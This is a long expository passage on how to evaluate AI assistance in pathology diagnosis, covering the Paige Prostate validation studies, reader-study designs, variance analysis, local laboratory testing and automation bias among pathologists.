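Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains*, had pathologists diagnose prostate biopsy slides on a screen and then look again with the output of Paige Prostate, a program that flags slides suspicious for cancer. The answer changed in 797 of 9,760 pairs of readings, so concordance was 91.8%. It would have been 91.8% whether the program had helped every time or done harm every time. To find out which, the investigators scored each reading against a reference diagnosis. Their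 published counts break down like this:

| Unassisted answer | Assisted answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74 |
| Wrong | Deferred | 267 |
| Deferred | Right | 288 |
| Right | Deferred | 114 |
| Deferred | Wrong | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 |

(Deferring here means asking for more stains, deeper cuts or a colleague's opinion, rather than for the glass slide.)

The reference diagnosis matters more in this kind of study than in a comparison of glass and screen. A wrong reference mostly adds noise to both methods in a glass-screen comparison, but here it can cause an improvement to be counted as an error. If the original pathologist overlooked a tiny cancer and the algorithm finds it, every reader who accepts the finding is scored as wrong.

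The Paige study was open to the opposite bias. The company trained its program on diagnoses from one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and the study's reference diagnoses came from the same hospital. A program that has learned a hospital's diagnostic habits will score well when it is compared with that hospital's diagnoses. This hardly matters for cancers confirmed by antibody stains, but it could matter for the ten slides that the study counted with the cancers even though their glands were only suspicious and fell short of a firm diagnosis.

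### Three different measurements

Papers about algorithms report three kinds of result that are easily confused. *Standalone performance* is how well the algorithm does on its own. *Assisted performance* is how well pathologists do when they can see its output. The *assistance effect* is the difference between assisted and unassisted performance, and it is the result that shows whether the algorithm helps.

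All three are available for the 610 slides that Raciti and colleagues used. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancer slides that a reader or program classifies as positive, and *specificity* is the share of benign slides classified as benign.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Pathologists alone | 88.7% | 97.3% |
| Pathologists with the program | 96.6% | 98.0% |

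The program's specificity can't be compared with the pathologists', because the investigators counted a deferral as correct and the program can't defer. Sensitivity can be compared more fairly. Pathologists using the program missed slightly more cancer slides than the program did alone, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right.

Standalone performance is the easiest to measure. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), by Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the FDA, describes it as a largely computational exercise that developers can repeat on many cases. But it doesn't determine how much the algorithm helps a pathologist. Suppose a pathologist misses ten of 100 cancers and an algorithm misses five. If the algorithm's five are among the pathologist's ten, it can help the pathologist find at most five more cancers. If it misses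 five different ones, it can help with all ten. How many the pathologist then finds depends on whether they believe the algorithm. For this reason, the FDA generally wants a study with real users whenever a clinician has to interpret a device's output.

Published standalone figures are also a poor guide to choosing between products. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* sets Paige's 97.4% sensitivity and 94.8% specificity beside another prostate algorithm's 90.1% and 99.6%. The second algorithm may just have a higher cutoff for flagging a slide, and developers can move that cutoff to trade sensitivity for specificity. The two algorithms were also tested on different slides.

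A high assisted score can also mislead if the pathologists didn't need help. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Cancer Diagnosis Improves the Efficiency of Pathologists in Prostatic Biopsies* (Eloy, Marques and colleagues, 2023) tested Paige Prostate with four pathologists and 105 biopsies. The pathologists were already 95% accurate without it, so their accuracy had little room to improve.

Assistance can lower readers' sensitivity even as it raises their overall accuracy, and a study that reports only accuracy will not show the loss. In *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI*, readers looked for significant prostate cancer in scans of 127 men, 53 of whom had it. With an algorithm's report, average specificity rose from 59.7% to 67.8% and overall accuracy from 72.4% to 74.8%. But average sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 84.5%, which means the average reader missed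 eight cancers instead of five.

Raciti and colleagues avoided that problem by testing sensitivity and specificity separately. They required sensitivity to improve by more than a set amount and specificity to fall by no more than a set margin.

### One sitting or two

In a *sequential* study, the pathologist reads a slide unaided, records a diagnosis, then sees the algorithm's output and may revise the diagnosis. In a *crossover* study, the pathologist reads the slide with and without the algorithm in separate sittings, with a washout period in between.

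The sequential layout credits the algorithm with any benefit of a second look. Pathologists may catch some of their own mistakes simply by looking again, as with the live checking in Leeds. They may also hurry the first reading because they know help is coming, which inflates the algorithm's apparent benefit, or try unusually hard to beat the algorithm, which reduces it.

Raciti and colleagues argue that the second look doesn't explain their result, because the program had classified the slide correctly in all 341 pairs where a wrong answer became right or deferred. This is decent evidence that the program's output influenced the pathologists. If they had only been rereading, they should occasionally have corrected a mistake on a slide that the program also got wrong. But the program was right on about 96% of all slides, so many corrections would have matched its output anyway. The counts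 can't show how many of the 341 mistakes the pathologists would have caught by rereading alone.

Although a crossover study has no built-in second look, readers' inconsistency, memory and practice can still affect the second sitting, as they can when pathologists compare glass and screen. In an earlier study of a prototype, Raciti had everyone read unaided first, with about four weeks between sittings. Sensitivity rose from 74% to 90% with the algorithm, but some of the increase could be due to familiarity with the task.

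*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* compares the two layouts directly, using radiologists' readings. In one of its two datasets, 19 observers looked for polyps on colon CT scans from 100 patients.

| | Sequential | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without software | 48.7% | 46.6% |
| Sensitivity with software | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | 3.4 (1.5 to 5.4) | 5.5 (1.5 to 9.7) |

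The observers did slightly better unaided when they knew the software would follow, so the sequential layout showed a smaller gain, with no sign that they had made less effort. Its confidence interval is also less than half as wide, because an observer's two scores for the same patient are much more alike when given minutes apart. The investigators concluded that both layouts give similar estimates and that the sequential one saves time and money. That seems right for these observers, though pathologists reading several hundred single slides for a fee might behave differently.

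Combining the layouts can show how much readers change their minds without an algorithm. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays unaided and then with one version of an algorithm, and a month later did the same with another version. Each X-ray therefore had two unaided readings to compare. A pathology laboratory could get a similar control within one sitting by asking pathologists to look at every slide twice and showing the algorithm's output on the second look for only a random half of the slides.

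The study design should also match how pathologists will use the tool. Paige Prostate is authorized as a second reader, for use after the pathologist has finished reading the slide, and the sequential study tested it that way. If a laboratory displays its marks from the start, pathologists may search the slide differently, and the study provides little evidence about that use.

### The Paige Prostate study, reported twice

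In September 2021, Paige Prostate became the first artificial intelligence system in pathology to receive such authorisation from the FDA. The agency's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, and the paper by Raciti and colleagues give different numbers for the same study.

Each pathologist saw one slide at a time and answered "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer". The program then labelled the slide suspicious or not suspicious. If the slide was suspicious, the program marked the single spot most likely to be cancer, but it gave no grade. The pathologist could then change their answer.

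| | FDA summary | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 527 (171 cancer, 356 benign) | 610 (190 cancer, 420 benign) |
| Pathologists | 16 | 18 in the abstract, 16 in the methods |
| Deferring on a benign slide | Wrong | Right |
| Sensitivity | 89.5% to 96.8% | 88.7% to 96.6% |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | 7.3 (3.9 to 11.4) | 8.0 (4.5 to 11.5) |
| Specificity | 88.4% to 89.5% | 97.3% to 98.0% |
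| Gain in points (95% interval) | 1.1 (−0.7 to 3.4) | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.2) |

The slide counts differ because some patients had contributed more than one slide, and the analysis for the FDA kept only one per patient, dropping 19 cancer slides and 64 benign ones.

Sixteen pathologists completed the study. The paper reports 9,760 pairs of readings, which is 16 × 610. Its abstract gives the number of pathologists as 18 without explanation, though two more may have enrolled and dropped out. The figure of 18 has been repeated elsewhere, for instance in the review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*. *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains*, a summary on Paige's website, has the right number but describes a washout period between the readings. The study had no washout period, and the paper gives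 reasons for leaving it out.

The nine-point gap in specificity comes almost entirely from deferrals. On the FDA's 356 benign slides, the average pathologist working unaided called 8.2 cancer and deferred on 32.9. The FDA counts both as errors, which gives a specificity of 88.4%. Counting only the 8.2 as errors gives (356 − 8.2) ÷ 356 = 97.7%, close to the paper's figure. The FDA's rule is stricter and probably more useful to a laboratory, since every deferral on a benign slide requires stains and time. Under that rule, the study didn't establish a gain in specificity.

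Deferrals also account for much of the gain in sensitivity. Of the 171 cancer slides, the average pathologist called 18.0 benign when working alone and 5.4 with the program, which Paige advertises as a 70% reduction in detection errors. When pathologists changed a "no cancer" answer on these slides, they usually changed it to "defer" (10.6 slides) rather than "cancer" (2.8). The share of cancer slides that they definitely called cancer rose from 75.6% to 80.2%. The program's main effect was therefore to make pathologists suspicious enough to order an antibody stain. Counting a deferral as a success is reasonable, because the stain would normally settle the question.

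Gains varied widely between pathologists. Sensitivity rose by between 0.6 and 24.0 points, and the two specialists in urological pathology gained 2.9 on average. Without the two generalists who gained most, the average gain falls from 7.3 points to 5.3. One of those two went from 73.1% sensitivity and 81.2% specificity to 97.1% and 94.9%. The assisted scores are almost the same as the program's own on the larger set of slides, which would be expected if this pathologist had mostly copied its answers. A careless first reading could also explain part of the gain. This pathologist accounted for 49 of the group's net gain of 60 correct benign readings, and without them the rise in specificity shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.2.

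A man having a prostate biopsy typically has 12 to 14 samples taken, and cancer is often present in several. If the pathologist misses it in one sample but finds it in another, the patient still gets a cancer diagnosis. The FDA therefore expected the benefit per patient to be substantially lower than the 7.3-point gain per slide. The pathologists in the study also couldn't order the extra stains they would use in practice when in doubt.

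*Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* tested Paige Prostate on 600 biopsy regions from 100 consecutive patients. Specificity was 93% for regions but 78% for patients, because one false alarm among six regions is enough to flag a man without cancer. The software flagged at least one region in every patient with cancer.

The authorisation study used slides enriched for small tumours. About half the cancer slides had a tumour half a millimetre across or smaller. Pathologists miss small tumours more often, so the average gain is probably larger than it would be with a routine mix, although Raciti and colleagues found gains for tumours of all sizes. The investigators also left out slides with blur, folds or other faults serious enough to hamper a diagnosis.

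The reference was the original report from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Specialists there had made the diagnoses on glass, using antibody stains, deeper cuts and expert opinions where needed, so these diagnoses are much more reliable than an ordinary reading of one slide. However, neither account describes anyone re-examining the benign slides for missed cancer.

Paige paid for the study, took part in its design and analysis, and employed most of the paper's authors. The result is credible evidence that general pathologists reviewing single slides miss fewer small cancers with this program. It doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many patients' diagnoses would change.

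### New pathologists and new slides

A laboratory that buys the program will use it with different pathologists and slides from those in the study. Whether a gain of 7.3 points would hold for them depends on how much the program's effect varies between pathologists and between slides. An appendix from the US National Academies on tests of mammography also separates these two sources of variation, and adds that the readers and cases in a study have to resemble those in the clinic.

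A *multi-reader multi-case* analysis accounts for variation among both readers and cases. Usually the study is *fully crossed*, meaning that every reader reads every case. In the cheaper *split-plot* version, described in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, not every reader reads every case. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) lists comparisons that suit such studies, including images with and without a computer aid, and scans versus microscopes.

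For sensitivity, a fully crossed analysis goes roughly as follows.

1. Give each pathologist a score for each cancer slide: +1 if only the assisted reading was right, −1 if only the unassisted reading was right, and 0 if the program made no difference.
2. Average each pathologist's scores over the slides. In the authorisation study, this gives 16 gains, from 0.6 to 24.0 points.
3. Average those gains. The result is 7.3 points.
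4. Work out how far that average might move with a new set of pathologists and a new set of slides.

The last step splits the uncertainty into three parts:

variance of the average = (reader variance ÷ readers) + (case variance ÷ cases) + (remaining variance ÷ (readers × cases)).

The remaining variance covers everything specific to one pathologist reading one slide, including lapses of attention. It shrinks fast because the study has so many readings, whereas reader variance shrinks only with more readers and case variance only with more cases.

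The FDA summary contains enough detail to estimate the three parts of the variance roughly, though it does not include this calculation. The spread of the 16 gains gives the contribution from readers, and the width of the published interval shows how much is left for slides. In squared percentage points, the three parts are about 2.3 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 3.6. The standard error is the square root of this total, 1.9 points.

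| What the analysis allows to vary | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 2,736 readings treated as independent | 6.3 to 8.4 points |
| Slides, with the same 16 pathologists | 5.1 to 9.6 points |
| Pathologists, with the same 171 slides | 4.2 to 10.4 points |
| Both (published) | 3.9 to 11.4 points |

Treating all the readings as independent would give an interval less than a third as wide as the published one. Even the second row is too optimistic for a buyer, because it describes only what would happen if the same 16 people read more slides.

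Differences between pathologists are the largest source of uncertainty here. Doubling the number of cancer slides would reduce the margin of error from about 3.7 points to 3.4, while doubling the number of pathologists would reduce it to about 3.0. Yet investigators often have a few colleagues read many slides, because slides are easier to obtain than pathologists.

The calculation treats the 16 pathologists as a random sample, although they were paid participants, and the slides as a random sample of the enriched kind the investigators chose. It also cannot correct for the second look, because that affects every pathologist and every slide.

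### What a laboratory has to test again

The CAP guideline doesn't cover algorithms, and *A Guide for the Deployment, Validation, and Accreditation* (2025) says that existing recommendations for digital tools are often too general to show a laboratory how to structure and document its tests.

American law is more specific about what manufacturers must do. Paige Prostate was the first product of its type, so its authorisation set the rules for later ones. Manufacturers must compare users' performance with and without the software, test it on more than one scanner, and describe in the labelling situations in which it may fail. Meeting these requirements does not show how well the product will work on a particular hospital's slides.

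Guidance from the Digital Pathology Association, summarised in The Pathologist in 2026, recommends that laboratories validate the scanner and the algorithm separately. If a laboratory tests only the combination and pathologists do badly, it can't tell whether the images were poor, the algorithm was wrong or the pathologists disregarded its correct results. Separate tests also detect a scanner whose images look fine to people but cause errors in the software.

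The FDA's authorisation covers Paige Prostate with one Philips scanner and one viewer. Even approved equipment gives slightly variable results. In a test that Innolitics also reproduces, staff scanned 35 cancer slides and 36 benign ones on three scanners. The program flagged all 35 cancers every time, but it wrongly flagged six of the benign slides on only one or two of the three scanners. A laboratory can repeat this test cheaply by scanning a few dozen slides several times and counting how often the program's answer changes.

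**Stains and slide preparation.** In Paige's standalone test for the FDA, the program wrongly flagged 3.3% of benign slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, which had supplied the company's training slides, and 8.1% of those from 217 other institutions. The FDA's summary attributes the false alarms to blur from uneven tissue thickness, pen marks and other artefacts, and suggests that differences in patients and slide preparation may explain the gap. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* describes another prostate algorithm whose false alarm rate varied more widely. Its specificity ranged from 87.5% to 97.6% across outside groups of patients, which means about 2 to 12 false alarms per 100 benign samples.

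Petrick and colleagues explain why a developer's own tests can miss this. If developers randomly split one hospital's slides into a training set and a test set, both share that hospital's stains and scanner, so the test understates how much results vary elsewhere. A laboratory's own slides are a much better check if none were used in training. They should include slides with the folds, ink and faded stains that investigators tend to exclude.

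**Case mix.** Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common cancer is, but the share of flags that are correct does. On the 610 slides in the published study, the program flagged 185 cancer slides and 22 benign ones, so about one flag in nine was false. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and specificity in a laboratory where 10% of slides contain cancer. Among 1,000 slides, it would flag about 97 of the 100 with cancer and 47 of the 900 without. About one flag in three would be false, and pathologists might start to ignore the program.

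These checks need only standalone results, so a laboratory can run them on its archive without anyone rereading the slides. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (Perincheri, Levi and colleagues, 2021) did this at Yale, comparing Paige Prostate's output on 1,876 of the hospital's own slides with the original glass diagnoses. Smaller sets give less precise estimates than they may appear to. If an algorithm flags 97 of 100 cancer slides, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. As in a comparison of glass and screen, experts should re-examine a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

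The assistance effect is much harder to measure locally. With the variances estimated above, a study with five pathologists and 100 cancer slides would have a margin of error of about six points, nearly as large as the effect. A department that size has to rely on larger studies for the average gain. It can still record every case in which a pathologist changes a diagnosis after seeing the algorithm's output, and have someone check which diagnosis was right. That would show whether its pathologists use the tool as those in the larger studies did. The department can keep this record during routine work too, because a new software version may behave differently.

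## When readers follow a wrong algorithm

A pathologist who changes a diagnosis after seeing an algorithm's output may be correcting a mistake or making one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement would have been better. Investigators who measure only how well pathologists agree can miss this bias, because pathologists who follow the same algorithm agree with each other even when it is wrong.

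### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose two pathologists classify slides as cancer or benign. Each is right on 90% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of slides and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Now suppose both always copy an algorithm that is also right on 90% of slides. They agree on 100% of slides but are no more accurate. The laboratory is worse off, because both pathologists are now wrong on 10% of slides instead of 1%, and they never disagree, so nobody is prompted to look again.

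Agreement can also rise because the pathologists become more accurate. If they keep working independently and each improves from 90% to 95% accuracy, their agreement rises from 82% to 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Agreement rises by 8.5 points and accuracy by 5, so a bigger rise in agreement than in accuracy doesn't prove that anyone is copying.

The best-known example is *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020). Fourteen pathologists and trainees graded biopsies unaided and, at least three months later, with an algorithm's grades and coloured outlines. The readers' median kappa with each other rose from 0.737 to 0.859. Their median kappa with an expert consensus rose from 0.799 to 0.872, so accuracy improved too.

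The algorithm alone scored 0.854 against the consensus. Nearly all the readers who had scored lower than this unaided improved with assistance, but none of the four who had scored higher did. This pattern would appear if readers drifted towards the algorithm's answers, though the best readers also had the least room to improve. Practice may also have raised the assisted scores, since everyone read unaided first.

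A newer trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough test for copying. Eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without an algorithm, four weeks apart and in random order. With the algorithm, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and kappa between the pathologists from 0.55 to 0.76. On one task, calling difficult frozen sections benign or malignant, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.0%. About half of these sections were malignant. If the pathologists' mistakes were unrelated, two pathologists would agree on 0.768² + 0.232² = 64% of cases unaided and 79% with the algorithm, giving kappas of about 0.29 and 0.58. The actual kappas were 0.37 and 0.62.

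The gain in accuracy is therefore enough to explain the gain in agreement. But the algorithm was wrong on only two of the 99 frozen-section cases, so the pathologists had almost no errors to copy.

### First answer, advice, final answer

To find out what happens when the algorithm is wrong, investigators need to sort every reading by the pathologist's answer without help, the algorithm's output and the final answer. Guo and colleagues published enough counts to do this. (One row, the 20 readings, comes from subtraction.)

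| Answer without the algorithm | Algorithm | Answer with the algorithm | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 473 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 324 |
| Right | Right | Right | 4,327 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

The *rate of helpful corrections* is the share of wrong first answers that pathologists corrected when the algorithm was right. From the table, this is 473 ÷ (473 + 324) = 59%. The *rate of right answers abandoned* is the share of right first answers that they gave up when the algorithm was wrong: 12 ÷ (12 + 22) = 35%.

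Guo and colleagues report two percentages that do not measure how often wrong advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. The first gives the same 12 readings as 0.2% of all 5,264, a figure that is small mainly because the algorithm was wrong in only 120 readings. The second is the 77.5% of those 120 readings (93) in which the final answer matched the wrong output. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had been wrong without the algorithm too.

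The 35% is a rough estimate from 34 readings of at most 15 cases. Even if those readings were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 54%. The "first" answers also came from a separate session, which for half the pathologists was the later one. The cases the algorithm got wrong were also hard for people, who got only 28% of them right unaided. Pathologists often change their minds about hard cases, so some of the 12 answers would probably have changed without any advice.

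### How an average hides the problem

Suppose pathologists read 500 slides and the algorithm is wrong on ten. If they follow the wrong advice half the time, they lose at most five right answers, or one percentage point of accuracy. If they would have made 50 mistakes alone and the algorithm helps them correct 20, they finish with 50 − 20 + 5 = 35 mistakes, and accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. A paper that reports only the three-point gain is accurate, but it doesn't show that pathologists gave up half their right answers on the slides the algorithm got wrong.

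Leaving aside changes of mind that have nothing to do with the advice,

change in accuracy = (share of readings where only the algorithm is right × rate of helpful corrections) − (share where only the pathologist is right × rate of right answers abandoned).

In the lung trial this comes to (15.1% × 59%) − (0.6% × 35%), or about 9 points gained and 0.2 lost. The loss is tiny because the algorithm was very accurate. With a weaker algorithm, the gain and loss can nearly cancel.

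Pathologists seem to have followed wrong advice in a study of liver cancer by Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*. Eleven pathologists sorted 80 slides into two types of cancer, and the assistant was right about 84% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 89.8% unaided to 91.4% with the assistant, a change small enough to be chance. But when the assistant was right, it multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, and when it was wrong, it cut them to a quarter. For a pathologist with a 90% chance of being right unaided, that chance would rise to 97% with right advice and fall to 69% with wrong advice. The assistant therefore had a strong influence in both directions, although the small average change could suggest that pathologists ignored it.

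### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias in pathology and tested whether time pressure makes it worse. They asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants first worked without assistance, then repeated the task two weeks later with an algorithm's estimates. The algorithm was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors, none of them planted, on the rest. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

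The algorithm reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The investigators also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, participants switched to the algorithm's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong. Although the average error fell, the switches that could affect a patient's test did slightly more harm than good.

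Rosbach and colleagues give the rate of automation bias as 7%, or 38 switches in 560 readings. As in the lung trial, the denominator includes every reading in which the algorithm was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the algorithm had been on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, only 140 readings would have been at risk, and the rate would be at least 27%. But nobody repeated the task without help, and a reader who estimates 24% one day can easily estimate 26% on another, so some of the 38 switches may not have been caused by the algorithm.

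Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The errors in them averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few readings chance could explain the gap. There is better evidence that people leaned on the algorithm more when they were rushed. The investigators scored each reading as

reliance = distance moved from first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still separating the final answer from the algorithm's).

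A score of 0 means the participant kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the algorithm's. Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the algorithm's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, and it was lower among more experienced participants. Meeting an adviser halfway is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to beat either one. It is less sensible when one estimate is far off and a treatment or test depends on a cutoff.

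The stakes are higher when a cancer is missed. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight French pathologists diagnose 115 biopsies from the larynx and the throat next to it, with and without an algorithm. With the algorithm, average kappa between the pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736. Accuracy rose a little for all four diagnoses, from normal tissue to invasive cancer, but the gain was statistically significant only for invasive cancer. The pathologists found 88.8% of invasive cancers with the algorithm and 82.7% without it, which works out to 35 misses instead of 54 in 312 readings.

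The algorithm missed six of the 39 cancers, so in 48 readings its advice could have led a pathologist to miss a cancer. Pathologists still diagnosed cancer in 29 of these readings and missed it in 19. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had found the cancer when working alone. The published counts don't show exactly how often pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis, but they had found the cancer alone in at most 34 of the 48 readings (these five plus the 29), so the rate is at least 5/34, or about 15%.

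The screen showed a low confidence score for all six missed cancers. Two head and neck specialists who got these cases wrong chose high-grade dysplasia, the diagnosis closest to cancer, while less experienced colleagues accepted the algorithm's "low-grade dysplasia" or "normal". Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence output. It might be simpler to hide that output, since seeing it barely improved the pathologists' kappa (0.522 to 0.533). Neither step would catch every error. The algorithm also overcalled three dysplasias as cancer, two of them with high confidence, though the pathologists corrected all three.

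### Planted errors in mammography

Real algorithms may make too few errors to study, so some investigators add errors deliberately. The clearest examples come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time after a right suggestion and 46% after a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These gaps combine the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, because the comparison does not include radiologists grading without advice.

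A 2026 study compared wrong AI advice with unaided reading. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that it used 60 mammograms, including 14 where the AI missed a cancer and 14 where it raised a false alarm. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the AI had apparently changed where they searched as well as how they judged what they saw. This is worrying for pathology, where a tumour may occupy a tiny part of a very large image.

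These numbers shouldn't be carried over to a pathology laboratory. Nearly half the AI's outputs in the second study were wrong, and a pathologist in doubt can often order another stain.

### The case that readers cope

Readers often overrule algorithms. In *iSight* (2026), pathologists scored protein stains and then saw an algorithm's scores. Where the two differed, the pathologists kept their own answer in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on what they were scoring. But overruling an algorithm can be a mistake. In the lung trial, pathologists kept a wrong answer in 324 of the 797 readings where the algorithm could have corrected them.

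A stronger argument is that correct advice usually helps more than wrong advice hurts. In a study of X-ray reading, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants answered before and after seeing an algorithm's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the algorithm was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, advice would raise average accuracy if the algorithm was right more than 4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8) = 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 to wrong advice, the break-even point would be 42%, and any algorithm a laboratory would consider buying is right far more often than that.

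So a good algorithm probably does raise net accuracy, as in the lung, larynx and prostate studies. But net accuracy counts every mistake equally. If an algorithm helps pathologists tell normal tissue from low-grade dysplasia in 20 patients but leads them to abandon a correct cancer diagnosis in five, their accuracy has improved, yet a surgeon might reasonably refuse it. To decide whether the algorithm is worth using, a laboratory needs to know how often pathologists abandon right answers for each dangerous diagnosis after seeing its advice, compared with how often the same pathologists do so on a second look without advice. It also needs to know how often the algorithm is wrong on the laboratory's own slides.

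The rates may change with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The rejection rate alone can't show which, but later evidence about the patient sometimes can. After radiologists diagnosed clots that the software had not flagged, a radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. This suggests some of the original diagnoses were wrong, although treatment may have dissolved some clots in the meantime.

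### Designing a study that can detect it

A study needs **enough wrong outputs** to estimate how often pathologists abandon a right answer. If they abandon five out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 96 right first answers on slides where the algorithm is wrong. In the lung trial, pathologists were right unaided in 34 of 120 such readings, so a similar study would need about 340 readings. A laboratory can find wrong outputs easily by running the algorithm over its archive and having experts confirm which outputs are wrong. If it has to plant errors, they should be believable. In a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, investigators secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by just one category. Real algorithms also tend to fail repeatedly on the same kind of case,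 and *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* imitated this with a fictitious AI that was always wrong on one type of simulated tissue.

If a study includes so many wrong outputs that pathologists find the algorithm wrong on every third slide, they will stop trusting it. The study would then underestimate how often they follow it in routine work, where errors are rare. The frequency of disease matters too. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) used equal numbers of cases from each diagnostic class in its reader study, which makes a positive result much less surprising than it would be in a clinic. A compromise is to spread the wrong outputs thinly over several weeks of reading. If the algorithm is wrong on 2% of slides, eight pathologists who each read 600 different slides will see 96 wrong outputs in total.

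The pathologist should record a diagnosis before seeing the algorithm's output, as in the sequential study by Raciti and colleagues, and the software should then lock that entry. This captures the pathologist's true first answer, which two separate sessions can't do. Investigators should publish the full table of first and final diagnoses, including the cases where a pathologist abandoned a correct answer.

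Committing to an answer before seeing the algorithm's output may make pathologists harder to sway. A study that locks the first answer will therefore probably underestimate automation bias if the laboratory plans to show the output from the start in routine work. The laboratory could also keep the lock in routine use, which takes a few seconds per case and preserves an independent opinion that a colleague can compare with the algorithm's when the two disagree.

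## What a passing result leaves open about safety

A digital system can pass a well-designed concordance study and still harm patients in ways the study could not detect. Pathologists may make the same mistake with both methods, bad scans may never reach the study's readers, and a dangerous failure may be too rare to appear in the sample. The laboratory may also change the system after testing it.

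### Errors that both readings share

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who ran the 1,992-case Philips trial, write that for validation, an "incorrect" diagnosis on the screen is as satisfactory as a "correct" one if the pathologist makes the same diagnosis under the microscope. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the scanner. But an error made both on the screen and under the microscope does not count against digital reading, as with the 236 pairs in which both readings had a major discordance with the original report. If the original report contains the same error, nobody records it.

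The Utrecht lymph node trial, CONFIDENT-B, gives an idea of how many errors can go unnoticed this way. According to *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, pathologists in the control group read ordinary stained slides on a screen without the algorithm. Whenever they saw no cancer, the laboratory added an antibody stain that makes tumour cells easy to spot. Before the stain, the pathologists had found 19 of the 34 specimens with metastases. They missed all seven that contained only isolated tumour cells, which usually don't affect treatment. They also missed seven of the 14 with micrometastases (deposits smaller than 2 mm) and one of the 13 with large metastases, both of which usually do affect treatment.

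If the same pathologists had also read those 90 specimens under a microscope, without the stain, and missed the same 15, their concordance would have been 100% and their sensitivity 56%.

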